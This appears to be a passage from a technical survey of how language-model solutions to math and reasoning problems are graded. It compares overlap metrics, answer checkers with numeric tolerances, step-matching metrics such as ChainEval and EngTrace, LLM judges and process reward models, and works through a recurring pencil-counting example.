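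CAP first turns the question and each answer into a statement, such as "Mia has 42 pencils left." An inference model then estimates whether the reference statement implies the candidate statement, and vice versa. The score in each direction is the probability of implication plus 0.3 times the probability of neither implication nor contradiction. CAP weights the reference-to-candidate score by 0.85 and the other by 0.15. Over all pairs of classes, it reached 77.7 percent.

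The formula also explains CAP's failures. Suppose the inference model is always certain and right. A partial answer follows from the reference but doesn't imply it, so it gets 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.3 = 0.895. A correct answer with true additions implies the reference but doesn't follow from it, so it gets 0.85 × 0.3 + 0.15 = 0.405. A different correct answer neither implies the reference nor follows from it, so it gets only 0.3. When Yotkova and colleagues applied CAP to answers from three language models, such answers averaged between 0.27 and 0.32, hardly better than wrong answers, which averaged between 0.23 and 0.39. Replacing similarity with inference helps, but comparing answers with a single reference still gives other correct answers low scores.

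Most of these answers are short, and none of the tests involves a chain of steps. The results support the case against overlap metrics, but they don't show how CAP would perform on worked solutions.

### Where overlap scores agree with people

Overlap metrics do track human labels on some tasks. In e-SNLI, a model explains whether one sentence follows from another. Golovneva and colleagues tested how well BERTScore tracked human labels for missing content in these explanations. It reached 0.590 even when it compared the explanation with the problem, and 0.661 when it used the reference. A good e-SNLI explanation is a sentence or two that reuses the problem's words, so an explanation that leaves something out has fewer matching words.

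For faulty logic in the same explanations, BERTScore got −0.141 when comparing them with the problem and −0.153 with the reference, neither significantly different from zero. ROUGE got −0.351 with the reference, so explanations with faulty logic tended to overlap with the reference more than the others did. Similarly, for the errors planted in EQASC, BERTScore compared with the problem reached 0.462 for a step inserted from another solution but only 0.052 for a negated one. In these tasks, overlap scores do best when an error adds or removes whole sentences.

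The results for GSM8K with the reference are harder to dismiss, because they concern mathematics and errors that a model really made.

| Expert label in GSM8K | BERTScore, with the problem | BERTScore, with the reference | ROUGE, with the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 0.173 | 0.505 | 0.591 |
| Missing step | 0.235 | 0.627 | 0.730 |
| Faulty logic | 0.138 | 0.483 | 0.575 |
| Arithmetic error | 0.113 | 0.677 | 0.715 |

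A Somers' D of 0.505 means BERTScore put about three quarters of the pairs in the right order, which is far better than the pencil examples suggest. The figures for arithmetic errors come from only seven solutions with such an error, but the other figures come from dozens.

The choice of solutions probably helped the metric. They came from a version of GPT-3 trained on GSM8K's own solutions, so its correct answers would often have followed the references in method and style. Its mistakes were also large. Of the 200 solutions, 81 lacked a necessary step and 57 contained faulty logic, while few matched the reference except for a single small error. Under these conditions, a low similarity score is a reasonable sign of an error. Current models write in their own style and make fewer mistakes on problems this easy, so the same metric could do much worse on their solutions.

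Differences in problem difficulty may also have raised these figures. The test pairs solutions to different problems, and harder problems tend to produce more errors. They also tend to produce longer, more varied solutions, which are less similar to the reference even when they are correct. A metric can therefore order a pair correctly because one problem was harder, without detecting any error. Sampling several solutions to each problem and pairing only solutions to the same problem would remove this effect.

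## Checking the values a solution passes through

A grader can ignore the reference solution's wording and use a program to extract the numbers or formulas from both solutions and compare only those. "5 × 12 = 60. 60 − 18 = 42." scored 0.172 under METEOR, but a comparison of values gives it full marks because it contains both of the reference's results, 60 and 42. Candidate B fails because its answer is 78 instead of 42.

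### Comparing final answers

The simplest check compares only the final answer with the reference. The program first has to extract that answer from the model's output, where it may appear in a box, a sentence or a list. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in such programs, cites evidence that the extraction method alone can shift scores on MATH by up to 10 points.

For a count such as 42 pencils, the two numbers should be identical. Measurements and long decimals need some room for rounding, so many programs accept an answer if its relative error is small enough:

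|answer − reference| / |reference| ≤ ε

With ε = 0.05, any whole number from 40 to 44 passes as the number of pencils left. The permitted error grows with the size of the reference. *Checking the Checkers* mentions a program that accepts answers off by one whenever the reference is 10,000 or more, as a relative tolerance of 0.0001 would allow. If the reference is 0, the formula divides by zero, so the program needs an absolute tolerance instead.

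Gull, Safder and colleagues (2025), in *ENGTRACE*, a benchmark of engineering problems, handle rounding and units in a single rule. In the October 2026 version, an answer ŷ matches a target y if, for some unit factor c,

|cŷ − y| ≤ max(0.002|y|, min(c·u(ŷ), 0.01|y|), u(y))

Here u(x) is one unit in the last digit that x displays. An answer passes if it is within 0.2 percent of the target, or within one unit in the last digit of either number. The tolerance based on the answer's last digit is capped at 1 percent, so heavy rounding doesn't pass. If the target is 0.3472, the rule accepts 0.35 but rejects 0.3.

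The unit factors include 60, 100, 1,000 and their inverses, so 3.5 kilonewtons matches 3,500 newtons. The program tries every factor regardless of the unit the model wrote, so "3.5 newtons" also matches 3,500 newtons. It also ignores minus signs because engineers differ on which direction is positive, though this would be a bad choice for a problem about profit and loss.

The formula accepts 41 and 43 for the pencils, because one unit in the last digit of 42 is 1. Gull and colleagues require the exact digits when a question specifies the rounding, and counts need an exact match too. One unit can be too wide a tolerance even for decimals. Their program accepted 3.44 minutes for a waiting time of 3.45, but the unrounded value is 3.4475, and both experts who read the answer marked 3.44 wrong.

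### Comparing formulas

Equivalent formulas, such as (x + 1)² and x² + 2x + 1, should count as the same answer. A program can test for this by subtracting one formula from the other and simplifying the difference. The formulas are equal if the result is zero, but they may also be equal when it isn't, because no simplifier covers every identity.

In *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics*, Snopov and Magai (2026) used SymPy, a Python library for algebra, to check 3,990 answers to research-level problems. SymPy accepted 39.2 percent. A panel of LLM judges then reviewed the rejected answers and overturned 747 of the rejections, nearly a third. Judged against the panel's decisions, SymPy alone gave the right verdict 81.3 percent of the time. That figure counts only wrong rejections as errors, because the panel never reviewed the answers SymPy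 accepted.

Two methods can reduce these rejections. *CWM* (2025), a report on a language model for code, describes a program that rewrites both formulas in many equivalent forms and accepts the answer if the two sets share a form. Gull and colleagues compare the values of both formulas at sample points. On 264 expert-graded verdicts, their method accepted 99 percent of the right formulas and none of the wrong ones, but they had used the same verdicts to settle the rule. On 30 later readings, it accepted 84 percent of the right ones.

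Whether two formulas are equal can also depend on what the variable stands for. For one signal-processing problem, the reference is cos(15πn/8), and a model answered cos(πn/8). These are different functions of a real number n, but they agree at every whole number, and n here counts samples. Both experts called the answer correct, but the program gave it half credit because, for that problem, it compared only the numbers in the formulas.

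Rule-based checkers err mostly by rejecting correct answers. According to *Checking the Checkers*, at least 99 percent of the mathematics answers they accept are right, but they reject 7 to 14 percent of correct ones on average. In general science, they reject 42 to 65 percent of correct answers. Notation causes many of the problems. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) gives examples in which a strict checker fails because of a box or a punctuation mark, and a more tolerant one fails on an answer made up of several separate ranges.

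*Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) describes a perturbation test for these checkers. The test rewrites a correct answer in ways that can't change its meaning, so every rejection is a mistake. Four checkers accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 percent of the same rewrites. A model's reported accuracy can therefore depend heavily on the checker.

The widely used Math-Verify library did far worse in *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), matching the true label in only 10 of 168 cases with complex mathematical answers. Guessing would get about half right, so the set probably consists mostly of cases that such checkers get wrong, and the result is not a typical error rate.

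### ChainEval: matching steps as well as answers

To catch candidate D, which any final-answer check accepts, a grader has to look at the intermediate values as well.

Xie, Orel and colleagues (2025), in *FinChain*, do this for finance problems. They wrote 290 templates, programs that draw random numbers, write a question and calculate every step of the solution. Their metric, ChainEval, compares a candidate with this solution as follows:

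1. As in ROSCOE, it calculates the cosine similarity between each reference step and each candidate step.
2. It compares the numerical results of the two steps. If they differ by more than 5 percent, the pair's similarity becomes 0.
3. It pairs up the steps by dynamic time warping, which finds the cheapest way to match two sequences in order. One step may match several neighboring steps, so the solutions can differ in length.
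4. It subtracts the average cost of the pairs from 1 to get an alignment score, and combines this with the final-answer check (1 or 0).

ChainEval = 0.9 × alignment + 0.1 × final answer

The table shows this calculation for the pencil solutions. Each sentence is a step, and the cost is 1 minus the similarity left after the second stage. The letter s stands for the similarity between C's "3.5 × 12 = 42" and the reference's second sentence.

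| Candidate | Match on step 1 | Match on step 2 | Alignment | ChainEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| C | 0 | s | s/2 | 0.10 + 0.45s |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.55 |

A now scores 0, and B loses more than half of its score. But C can at best tie with D, and only if s = 1. With s = 0.5, C scores 0.33, below B.

The similarity also lowers the scores of correct solutions that follow the reference's route, because the score for a step with the right value depends on how closely its wording resembles the reference. GPT-4.1 had the highest answer accuracy of the models tested on the full test, at 84.7 percent, but its average ChainEval score was 65.3 percent.

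Xie and colleagues tested ChainEval on 100 solutions by five models, which financial experts rated from one to five for reasoning quality. They measured agreement with the experts by Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two scores put the solutions in the same order. ChainEval reached 0.655, ROUGE at most 0.469 and BERTScore 0.287. This is good evidence that comparing values helps, at least for problems where most solutions follow the standard formula.

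It is weaker evidence for the details of the metric. The experts also rated the final answers, and those ratings correlated above 0.94 with their ratings of the reasoning, so the sample must have contained few solutions like D. The tolerance also made little difference. Without the final-answer term, the correlation was 0.64 at a tolerance of 5 percent and 0.59 at 75 percent, where 70 pencils would count as a match for 42. The five models ranged from GPT-5 to much weaker ones, so a crude comparison of values may have been enough to rank most of the solutions.

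Xie and colleagues justify the 5 percent by an auditing convention that treats smaller deviations as immaterial. But that convention is about whether an error would matter to readers of a company's accounts, and a wrong calculation can be off by much less than 5 percent.

### Partial credit for nearly right values

Arabov (2026), in *RusFinChain*, applied the same approach to 5,280 finance problems in Russian and changed two parts of the metric. One is the cut-off. Instead of giving a value either full credit or none, Arabov gives it

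exp(−δ² / 2σ²)

where δ is the difference between the two values divided by the larger one, and σ is 0.15 for steps and 0.05 for final answers. A step that is 15 percent off gets 0.61, and one that is 30 percent off gets 0.14. The other change replaces dynamic time warping with a soft alignment, in which every reference step is compared with all candidate steps at once and the best matches get the most weight. If a step matches two candidate steps at 0.9 and 0.6, their weights are 0.95 and 0.05, which gives 0.89. The order of the steps no longer matters, so a solution can do independent calculations in any order.

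Neither change helps candidate C, whose correct value of 3.5 boxes gets almost no credit when compared with the reference's 60 pencils. Candidate D still gets 0.54 for its incorrect value of 50. Partial credit makes sense for rounding, but the difference between 50 and 60 doesn't come from rounding.

Arabov tested eight open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Under the older matching rule, with a 15 percent tolerance, the average step F1 was about 0.65, but only 29.4 percent of the final answers were correct. The mean BERTScore was 0.671. Arabov calls the difference between step scores and answer accuracy a reasoning gap and attributes it mainly to mistakes in the final calculation.

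The gap may arise partly because most of the problems take two to four steps, and an answer usually needs all of them to be right. If each of three steps were right 65 percent of the time, independently of the others, all three would be right 27 percent of the time (0.65³). The tolerances add to the gap, because a last step that is 10 percent off counts as a match, while the same number is marked wrong as a final answer, where the limit is 5 percent.

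The new metrics correlated more strongly with final-answer correctness than the old ones. The soft alignment had a Spearman correlation of 0.479, against 0.38 to 0.46 for the original ChainEval measures and 0.331 for BERTScore. But a final-answer check measures correctness directly. A step metric is useful when the steps and the answer disagree, and this test counts D as a success. Arabov had not yet compared the scores with human ratings of the reasoning.

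A 5 percent tolerance can accept an answer reached with the wrong formula. In one example, an investment earns 12.33 percent while inflation is 4.55 percent, and the question asks for the real return. The correct formula, 1.1233 / 1.0455 − 1, gives 7.44 percent. A model subtracted inflation from the return and got 7.78, which is 4.6 percent too high. *RusFinChain* lists this as a wrong final answer, although its own rule would accept it. It also marks a tax bill of 25,705 rubles as wrong, although that is within 5 percent of the correct 25,805.26. Either the program doesn't follow the published rule, or someone filled in these verdicts by hand.

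### EngTrace: milestones and displayed arithmetic

EngTrace drops the similarity of wording altogether. Its 150 templates cover five branches of engineering, and each produces 15 versions of a problem, 2,250 in all. Because a template calculates the whole solution, Gull and colleagues know every milestone, meaning every value that the reference computes and the question does not give. The final answer usually counts as one. A candidate reaches a milestone if the value appears anywhere in its solution, within 0.5 percent and under any of the unit factors. An LLM judge rules on those that the program can't find. Milestone coverage is then

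milestones reached / all milestones

The program doesn't check what a number stands for or where it appears, so a value can match by coincidence. To estimate how often this happens, Gull and colleagues matched wrong answers against the milestones of another version of the same problem. At most 17.5 percent matched. Against the right milestones, the match rate for the four weakest models' wrong answers was 46 to 59 percent, so these solutions usually got part of the way to the correct answer. Up to a quarter of these wrong solutions reached every milestone.

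A separate check, which needs no reference solution, recalculates every equation it can parse in the candidate and flags any result that is not correctly rounded. For example, it flags 0.92979^(2/3) = 0.95300, because the value is 0.95263. The check needs to be this strict, because when Gull and colleagues allowed a 1 percent tolerance, it found only 4 percent of the wrong steps in solutions with correct answers, down from 43 percent.

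To validate these checks, three engineers labeled each of 300 solutions step by step. The final-answer check matched their labels on 93.0 percent of the answers. Milestone matching reached an F1 of 0.926 against their labels without the judge and 0.958 with it. These figures are somewhat optimistic because some of the settings were chosen using the same solutions. On other models' solutions, experts reached a decision on 189 arithmetic flags and confirmed 171 of them.

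Gull and colleagues then tested eleven models. The best had nearly the same final-answer accuracy, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 98.8 percent and Claude Sonnet 5 at 98.7 percent. But the check flagged an arithmetic slip in 0.6 percent of DeepSeek's correct answers and 14.3 percent of Claude's. Qwen3-235B had the highest rate, at 23.2 percent.

These rates don't rank the models by how well they calculate. The check could parse about 10 calculations in an average solution by Qwen3-235B and about 3 in one by DeepSeek, and it has fewer chances to find an error when a model shows less of its arithmetic. An error can also be as small as a wrong last digit. A tutor can still use the flags to find lines worth reading.

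### What the pencil solutions score

The pencil reference has two milestones, 60 and 42. For the arithmetic check, suppose that each candidate also writes its calculations as equations.

| Candidate | Final answer | Milestones reached | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Wrong | 0 of 2 | 5 × 12 = 50 is wrong |
| B | Wrong | 1 of 2 (60) | 60 + 18 = 78 is right |
| C | Right | 1 of 2 (42) | All right |
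| D | Right | 1 of 2 (42) | 5 × 12 = 50 and 50 − 18 = 42 are wrong |

C is correct and D is invalid, but they have the same final answer and the same milestone coverage, so only the arithmetic check separates them. That check doesn't catch B's mistake, because B added correctly when adding was the wrong operation. Together, the final-answer and arithmetic checks accept C and reject the other three solutions without using milestones.

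That result depends on having equations to check. In their original wording, A, B and D give their results in sentences such as "5 boxes of 12 pencils hold 50 pencils", so a program that looks for equals signs finds nothing to recalculate. Asking models to write out their calculations makes this check much more useful.

EngTrace includes a case like C. One problem is to find a fluid's vorticity, a measure of local rotation, at the point (1.3, 1.1) from its velocity. The reference calculates two derivatives there, 2.6 and −1.3, and subtracts to get 3.9. A model combined the derivatives first, found that the vorticity is 3x, and calculated 3 × 1.3 = 3.9. Its solution is valid but reaches only one of the three milestones, the final 3.9.

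Gull and colleagues also calculate a version of coverage that leaves out milestones a solution didn't need. This raises the fluid solution to 1 of 1, and would do the same for C while leaving D at 1 of 2. The LLM judge decides which milestones a solution needed, and it can be too lenient. In a test with 88 altered values that no solution contained, it marked 22 as unnecessary. The main results therefore give no credit for skipped milestones, and Gull and colleagues describe coverage as measuring how much of the reference's route a solution states.

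Some errors don't change any of the numbers in a solution. Gull and colleagues took 60 sound solutions and misstated one rule or formula in each without changing a digit. One solution calculates the hydraulic radius of a channel, which is its area divided by its wetted perimeter, A/P. The altered step reads "R = P / A = 6.48 / 7.5 = 0.864 m". The formula is inverted, but 6.48 is the area and 7.5 the perimeter, so the arithmetic and the result are both correct. The deterministic checks caught none of the 60 errors.

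### Errors in the reference

Checking a solution against a reference can also give wrong results when the reference itself is wrong. Xie and colleagues wrote 290 templates with the help of a language model, and financial experts found faults in 29 of them. Twelve involved units, rounding or how numbers were presented, and at most eight involved a wrong formula or faulty calculation. Some errors may remain because, after a joint trial on 20 templates, each of the others was read by only one expert. A mistake in a template matters more than one in a single solution because it recurs in every problem the template produces.

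Arabov argues that the solutions in *RusFinChain* are sound because each inherits the correctness of its template, but the first worked example contains an error. Someone invests 50,000 rubles for two years at 7.5 percent, compounded quarterly. The printed solution is

50,000 × 1.01875⁸ = 58,123.45

The correct amount is about 58,011.08. The digits 12345 look like a placeholder that someone forgot to replace. The difference is 0.19 percent, so a model that calculates correctly still passes at tolerances of 5 percent, 0.5 percent and, narrowly, EngTrace's 0.2 percent. The tolerance prevents an unfair grade here, but anyone who looks for bad references by checking where good models fail will miss the mistake.

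Another example in the same work has the opposite effect. It gives the return of a portfolio as

0.23 × 10.81 + 0.18 × 3.42 + 0.30 × 9.57 + 0.30 × 11.24 = 9.27

The sum is actually 9.34. The four weights add up to 1.01, so the program may have calculated with exact weights and printed rounded ones. A model that works correctly from the printed numbers ends up about 0.8 percent away from the reference, so its answer passes with a 5 percent tolerance but fails with a 0.5 percent tolerance.

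Recalculating every printed equation from its printed numbers catches both errors, and a grader would run the same check on a candidate solution. Gull and colleagues ran it on 500 versions of each template before using any of them. This check can't detect a wrong formula or an ambiguous question, so they also had three experts per branch solve a version of each template by hand before seeing its solution. To test the experts, they planted four faulty templates in each branch, and every expert rejected all four.

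Three language models had screened the templates and passed 147 of the 150, but in the first round of expert review, a majority of the experts rejected 15 of those. The experts unanimously approved every template only after six rounds. Few people who grade a model's solutions can arrange a review like that, but they can recalculate the printed equations in a set of references with a short program in a few minutes.

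## Having a language model judge the steps

To find candidate B's mistake, a grader has to notice that Mia gave the pencils away, because recalculating the arithmetic doesn't reveal it. An LLM judge, a language model asked to grade a solution or a step, can detect this mistake because its input includes the problem as well as the solution. But LLM judges don't catch every mistake, and none of four judges flagged more than about a third of the misstated rules that Gull and colleagues had planted.

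### What the judge sees and what it returns

At a minimum, a judge needs the problem and the candidate solution. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) includes a prompt for proofs that supplies only these two, with instructions to return a score from 0 to 7, an explanation and a list of errors. The judge then has to work out what a correct solution requires. Adding the reference solution, a list of milestones, or a marking scheme that gives the points for each result can help. For the pencil problem, a marking scheme might award one point for finding how many pencils Mia bought and another for subtracting the 18.

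The judge can label every step, name the first wrong step or give a grade. A good judge would return the following for the pencil candidates.

| Candidate | Label for each step | First wrong step | Points out of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Wrong, right | 1 | 1 |
| B | Right, wrong | 2 | 1 |
| C | Right, right | None | 2 |
| D | Wrong, wrong | 1 | 0 |

Labeling each step gives the most information, but it requires a rule for steps that come after an error. Here, such a step counts as right if it follows from the earlier ones. Naming only the first wrong step requires no such rule, but then A and D get the same result.

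A grade allows partial credit, which helps when a program has to choose among several imperfect solutions. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, had OpenAI's o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 competition problems and then pick the best one. Human experts gave its picks an average of 4.14 points when o3 had graded the proofs from 0 to 7, and 2.48 when it could only mark them correct or incorrect. Each 0-to-7 grade was the median of five runs with a reference and a marking scheme, which probably explains part of the gap.

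### Early methods without a reference

ReCEval, which Prasad, Saha and colleagues published in 2023, scores each step for correctness and informativeness. A step is correct if its conclusion follows from the premises it states and doesn't contradict the problem or the earlier steps. Informativeness is how much the step helps to reach the answer. A language model estimates the probability of the answer before and after reading the step, and the score is

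log P(answer | steps so far) − log P(answer | earlier steps)

Suppose that reading "5 boxes of 12 pencils hold 60 pencils" raises the probability of the answer 42 from 0.2 to 0.5. The step's informativeness is then ln(0.5 / 0.2) ≈ 0.92. Repeating the step would add almost no information, although the repeated step would still be correct.

In SOCREVAL, He, Zhang and Roth had GPT-4 do the whole evaluation. The model writes its own answer, comments on the candidate's reasoning and then rates the reasoning's overall quality from 1 to 5. No person has to write a reference, but GPT-4's own answer serves as one, so a mistake in it can distort the rating.

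ReasonEval, by Xia, Li and colleagues (2024), uses a model trained for the task. For each step, the model estimates the probability that it is positive (correct and useful), neutral (correct but no help) or negative (wrong). The scores are

validity = P(positive) + P(neutral)

redundancy = P(neutral)

A solution's validity is the lowest validity among its steps, and its redundancy is the highest redundancy among them. Suppose the pencil reference ended by checking that 42 + 18 = 60, and the model gave this step probabilities of 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05. The step's validity would be 0.95 and its redundancy 0.70, so it would not make the solution look wrong.

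### Trained step verifiers and ProcessBench

ReasonEval is an early process reward model, a verifier that people train to score every step. Training usually minimizes the cross-entropy loss

−Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

where y is 1 for a valid step and 0 for a wrong one, and p is the model's estimate of the probability that the step is valid. If the model gives both of B's steps a probability of 0.9, the valid first step adds 0.11 to the loss and the wrong second step adds 2.30.

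The hard part is getting the labels. PRM800K has human labels for the steps of many solutions to MATH problems, but such labels are expensive. Math-Shepherd avoids the expense by having a model continue each partial solution several times and counting how often it reaches the right answer. Zheng and colleagues object that the labels then depend on which model writes the continuations, and that models sometimes reach the right answer through wrong steps. For example, if a continuation of D's first sentence ends in 42, it counts in favor of "50 pencils".

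Zheng and colleagues built *ProcessBench* to test how well verifiers and prompted judges find errors. The judge reads one of 3,400 solutions and returns the position of the first wrong step, or −1 if there is none. Let e be the share of flawed solutions for which it names exactly the right step, and c the share of correct solutions that it accepts. The score is

F1 = 2ec / (e + c)

A judge that accepts everything has c = 1 and e = 0, so its F1 is 0. The table gives average F1 scores, as percentages, for some process reward models and prompted language models.

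| Judge | Kind | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-7B | Process reward model | 31.5 |
| ReasonEval-34B | Process reward model | 51.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | Process reward model | 56.5 |
| GPT-4o | Prompted | 61.9 |
| GPT-5.5, without and with extended thinking | Prompted | 72.7 and 80.1 |
| GPRM-14B | Process reward model | 75.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Process reward model | 78.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, without and with extended thinking | Prompted | 83.4 and 84.4 |
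| o1-mini | Prompted | 87.9 |

Zheng and colleagues measured o1-mini's score in 2024, while *LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the scores for GPT-5.5 and Gemini. The studies may have used different prompts, so comparing their scores doesn't establish that o1-mini is still the better judge, but the task is still not trivial for newer models.

Seeing how the solution continues also helps a verifier. In *GPRM*, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained a verifier that reads the problem, the earlier steps with its own verdicts on them, the current step and all the later ones. It placed the first error at the wrong step in 37.6 percent of cases without the later steps and in 15.7 percent with them. This is partly because models often correct their own mistakes, as in "5 × 12 = 50. No, 60." A verifier that reads only the first of these sentences has to call it an error. On *ProcessBench*,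 the new verifier leads GenPRM-7B by only 1.5 points. The 5.4-point improvement reported in the abstract is over R-PRM, another model in the same table.

Researchers still disagree about how much human labeling these verifiers need. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* reports that a verifier trained without step labels beat a prompted judge by 8 to 14 points on the four parts of *ProcessBench*. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a verifier trained on automatically generated labels had a very low F1, and a model with large-scale step supervision scored highest.

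Skill at judging steps in mathematics carries over poorly to other subjects. Sun and colleagues collected 3,595 solutions to science and logic problems, in which trained annotators had marked the first error. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 37.4 on these solutions, down from 78.3 in mathematics, and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 63.8, down from 83.4.

### SPARE: aligning and labeling in one pass

A reference solution can also supply the step labels. Rizvi, Zhu and Gurevych, in *SPARE*, prompt a language model with the problem, the reference and the candidate. In a single response, the model goes through the candidate's steps and writes down for each one:

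- the sentences of the problem, the reference steps and the other candidate steps that bear on it
- an explanation of whether it is right
- the kind of error, if any
- a label of +1 or −1

A step can align with several others, because solutions differ in how much they put into one step. It can also align with nothing in the reference. For the pencil solutions, a correct annotation would look like this.

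| Candidate step | Aligned with | Label |
|---|---|---|
| C: "18 pencils fill 1.5 boxes, so 3.5 boxes are left." | The 12, 5 and 18 in the problem | +1 |
| C: "3.5 × 12 = 42." | Reference step 2, C's first step and the 12 in the problem | +1 |
| D: "5 boxes of 12 pencils hold 50 pencils." | Reference step 1 | −1 |
| D: "Giving away 18 pencils leaves 42 pencils." | Reference step 2 and D's first step | −1 |

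This format separates whether a step is correct from whether it appears in the reference. C's first step gets +1 although the reference has no matching step, and D's second step gets −1 although it matches a reference step exactly.

Rizvi and colleagues compared labels from a small model, Llama-3-8B, with their own hand-made labels for 30 GSM8K and 56 MATH solutions. The model's labels matched theirs on 87.5 percent of the GSM8K steps and 76.2 percent of the MATH steps. Labels from repeated continuations, as in Math-Shepherd, were about as accurate but took 2.3 times as many tokens. An older method, which uses an inference model to match each step to a single reference step, reached 75.6 percent on GSM8K. About a fifth of the steps needed more than one match, which may explain part of the difference.

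SPARE, which uses the reference solution, is more lenient than labeling by repeated continuations. For steps with a single match, SPARE found 70 percent of the wrong ones, and 83 percent of the steps it labeled wrong were in fact wrong. Labeling by repeated continuations found 85 percent of the wrong steps, but more of the steps this method labeled wrong were correct.

Verifiers trained on SPARE labels are more lenient still. On the Omni-MATH part of *ProcessBench*, one based on Qwen2.5-3B accepted 83.8 percent of the correct solutions but located only 14.0 percent of the first errors, and one based on Llama-3-8B located 2.8 percent. A verifier that accepts nearly everything would also have the high acceptance rate on correct solutions that Rizvi and colleagues present as a strength. These verifiers grade without a reference solution, because SPARE uses references only to label the training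 data.

### Letting the judge see the solution

Srivatsa and colleagues measured how much a reference solution helps a judge find the first error. They used 1,002 flawed solutions to GSM8K problems from the VtG dataset, with about 6 steps each, and 2,077 flawed solutions from PRM800K, with about 13. Six models judged each solution alone, with the reference, and with a corrected version of it. The model made the corrected version by rewriting the flawed solution with the reference in view, keeping the original method and changing only what was necessary.

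Srivatsa and colleagues illustrate the idea with a problem about finding the number of kitchens in a space station. The station has 72 rooms in three identical sections, each with 12 bedrooms, 7 bathrooms and some kitchens. The reference solution divides 72 by 3, subtracts the 19 other rooms to get 5 kitchens per section, and multiplies by 3 to get 15. The student writes 3(19 + x) = 72, finds x = 5 and gives 5 as the answer. Almost every line differs from the reference, although only the end is wrong. The corrected version keeps the student's equation and adds 3 × 5 = 15 at the end, so it first differs from the student's solution at the error.

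The table shows how often each model named exactly the right step, in percent. Guessing would give 18.3 on VtG and 9.5 on PRM800K.

| Model | VtG, alone | VtG, reference | VtG, corrected | PRM800K, alone | PRM800K, reference | PRM800K, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 42.5 | 49.5 | 61.3 | 19.6 | 24.1 | 33.0 |
| Llama3.1-70B | 49.1 | 58.0 | 64.2 | 24.5 | 34.2 | 38.4 |
| Llama3.1-405B | 49.9 | 62.4 | 64.8 | 24.1 | 39.5 | 47.9 |
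| GPT-4o | 54.5 | 63.6 | 64.6 | 39.3 | 43.7 | 49.4 |
| LearnLM-1.5-Pro | 54.9 | 64.1 | 63.7 | 42.5 | 49.7 | 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 45.0 | 30.4 | 19.1 | 21.9 | 28.5 | 21.5 |

Excluding Qwen, the reference raised average accuracy by about 9 points on VtG and 8 on PRM800K. Replacing it with the corrected version added another 4 and 6 points, so the reference accounts for more than half of the total gain. Even with the corrected version, these models misplaced the error in more than a third of the short solutions and about half or more of the long ones.

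The method can backfire when the correction itself contains errors, as happened with Qwen2.5-72B-Math. In one problem, James will be 35 in five years, and Matt will then be twice his age. The student wrote 2(x + 5) = 35, where x is Matt's current age. Qwen's correction, x + 5 = 35/2, repeated the mistake. The model then derived x = 30 and, a few lines later, x = 65, the answer in the reference. A judge comparing the student's work with this text will look for the error in the wrong place. In a manual check, about 70 percent of Qwen's corrections were sound, compared with more than 93 percent for most of the other models.

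Srivatsa and colleagues used BERTScore recall to measure how closely each comparison text followed the student's solution up to the first error.

| Comparison text | VtG | PRM800K |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 89.5 | 85.1 |
| Corrected versions, lowest to highest by model | 94.8–96.2 | 87.7–95.9 |

The corrected versions are closer to the student's solution, as intended. In an analysis of what predicts whether a judge finds the error, BERTScore recall was the most important of 13 features. Qwen's corrected versions scored 95.0 on VtG, slightly above Llama3-70B's. BERTScore worked here because the task was to measure how similar two solutions are, but it does not measure whether a correction is sound.

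Every solution in this experiment contained an error, and the judges were told so. The results therefore don't show how often a judge with a reference would reject a correct solution.

### Marking schemes and other methods

A marking scheme helps a judge more than a reference solution does when grading proofs, which often have no final answer to compare. Ma and colleagues had experts grade 435 model-written proofs from 0 to 7, then gave judges different amounts of information. In the table, the error is the average distance between the judge's grade and the experts' grade, and the bias is positive if the judge's grades were too high.

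| Judge sees | o3, error | o3, bias | DeepSeek-R1, error | DeepSeek-R1, bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem and proof only | 1.68 | +0.92 | 2.84 | +2.58 |
| Reference | 1.33 | +0.48 | 2.74 | +2.45 |
| Marking scheme | 1.07 | −0.38 | 1.30 | +0.42 |
| Both | 0.96 | −0.01 | 1.36 | +0.73 |

The reference barely helped R1, but the marking scheme more than halved its error. A likely reason is that a reference shows a complete proof but not how much credit a partial one should get. The comparison favors the marking scheme, though, because the experts graded with the same one. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 a newly generated scheme instead, it agreed with the experts less.

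A marking scheme also brings back the problem of valid solutions that take a different route. C never finds how many pencils Mia bought, so a judge applying the pencil scheme literally would take away a point. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) instructs judges to map the steps of a different but valid method to equivalent checkpoints. A judge could then award C the point for "3.5 boxes are left". *QED-Nano* (2026) uses a grading prompt that ranks mathematical validity above everything else and describes the reference as "an anchor for sufficiency, not exclusivity". A prompt in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) similarly instructs the judge not to require the same order, lemmas or technique as the reference.

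Whether judges follow such instructions depends on the model. Ma and colleagues compared a flexible instruction of this kind with a strict one that penalizes any departure from the scheme. For o3, the flexible instruction gave the smaller error (0.96 against 1.10). For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strict one gave the smaller error (1.23 against 1.34), but it made the model worse at ranking proofs for the same problem. Gemini's grades were too generous to begin with, so the strict instruction probably reduced the error by lowering them generally, including those of some good proofs.

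### How judges go wrong

Judges are often too lenient, especially without a reference or marking scheme. In the experiments, o3 without either overrated poor proofs (those worth 0 to 2 points) by an average of 1.7 points. It underrated good proofs, and adding the reference and marking scheme raised their grades by 0.8 points. Without them, o3 couldn't tell how far a proof had got, so its grades bunched towards the middle.

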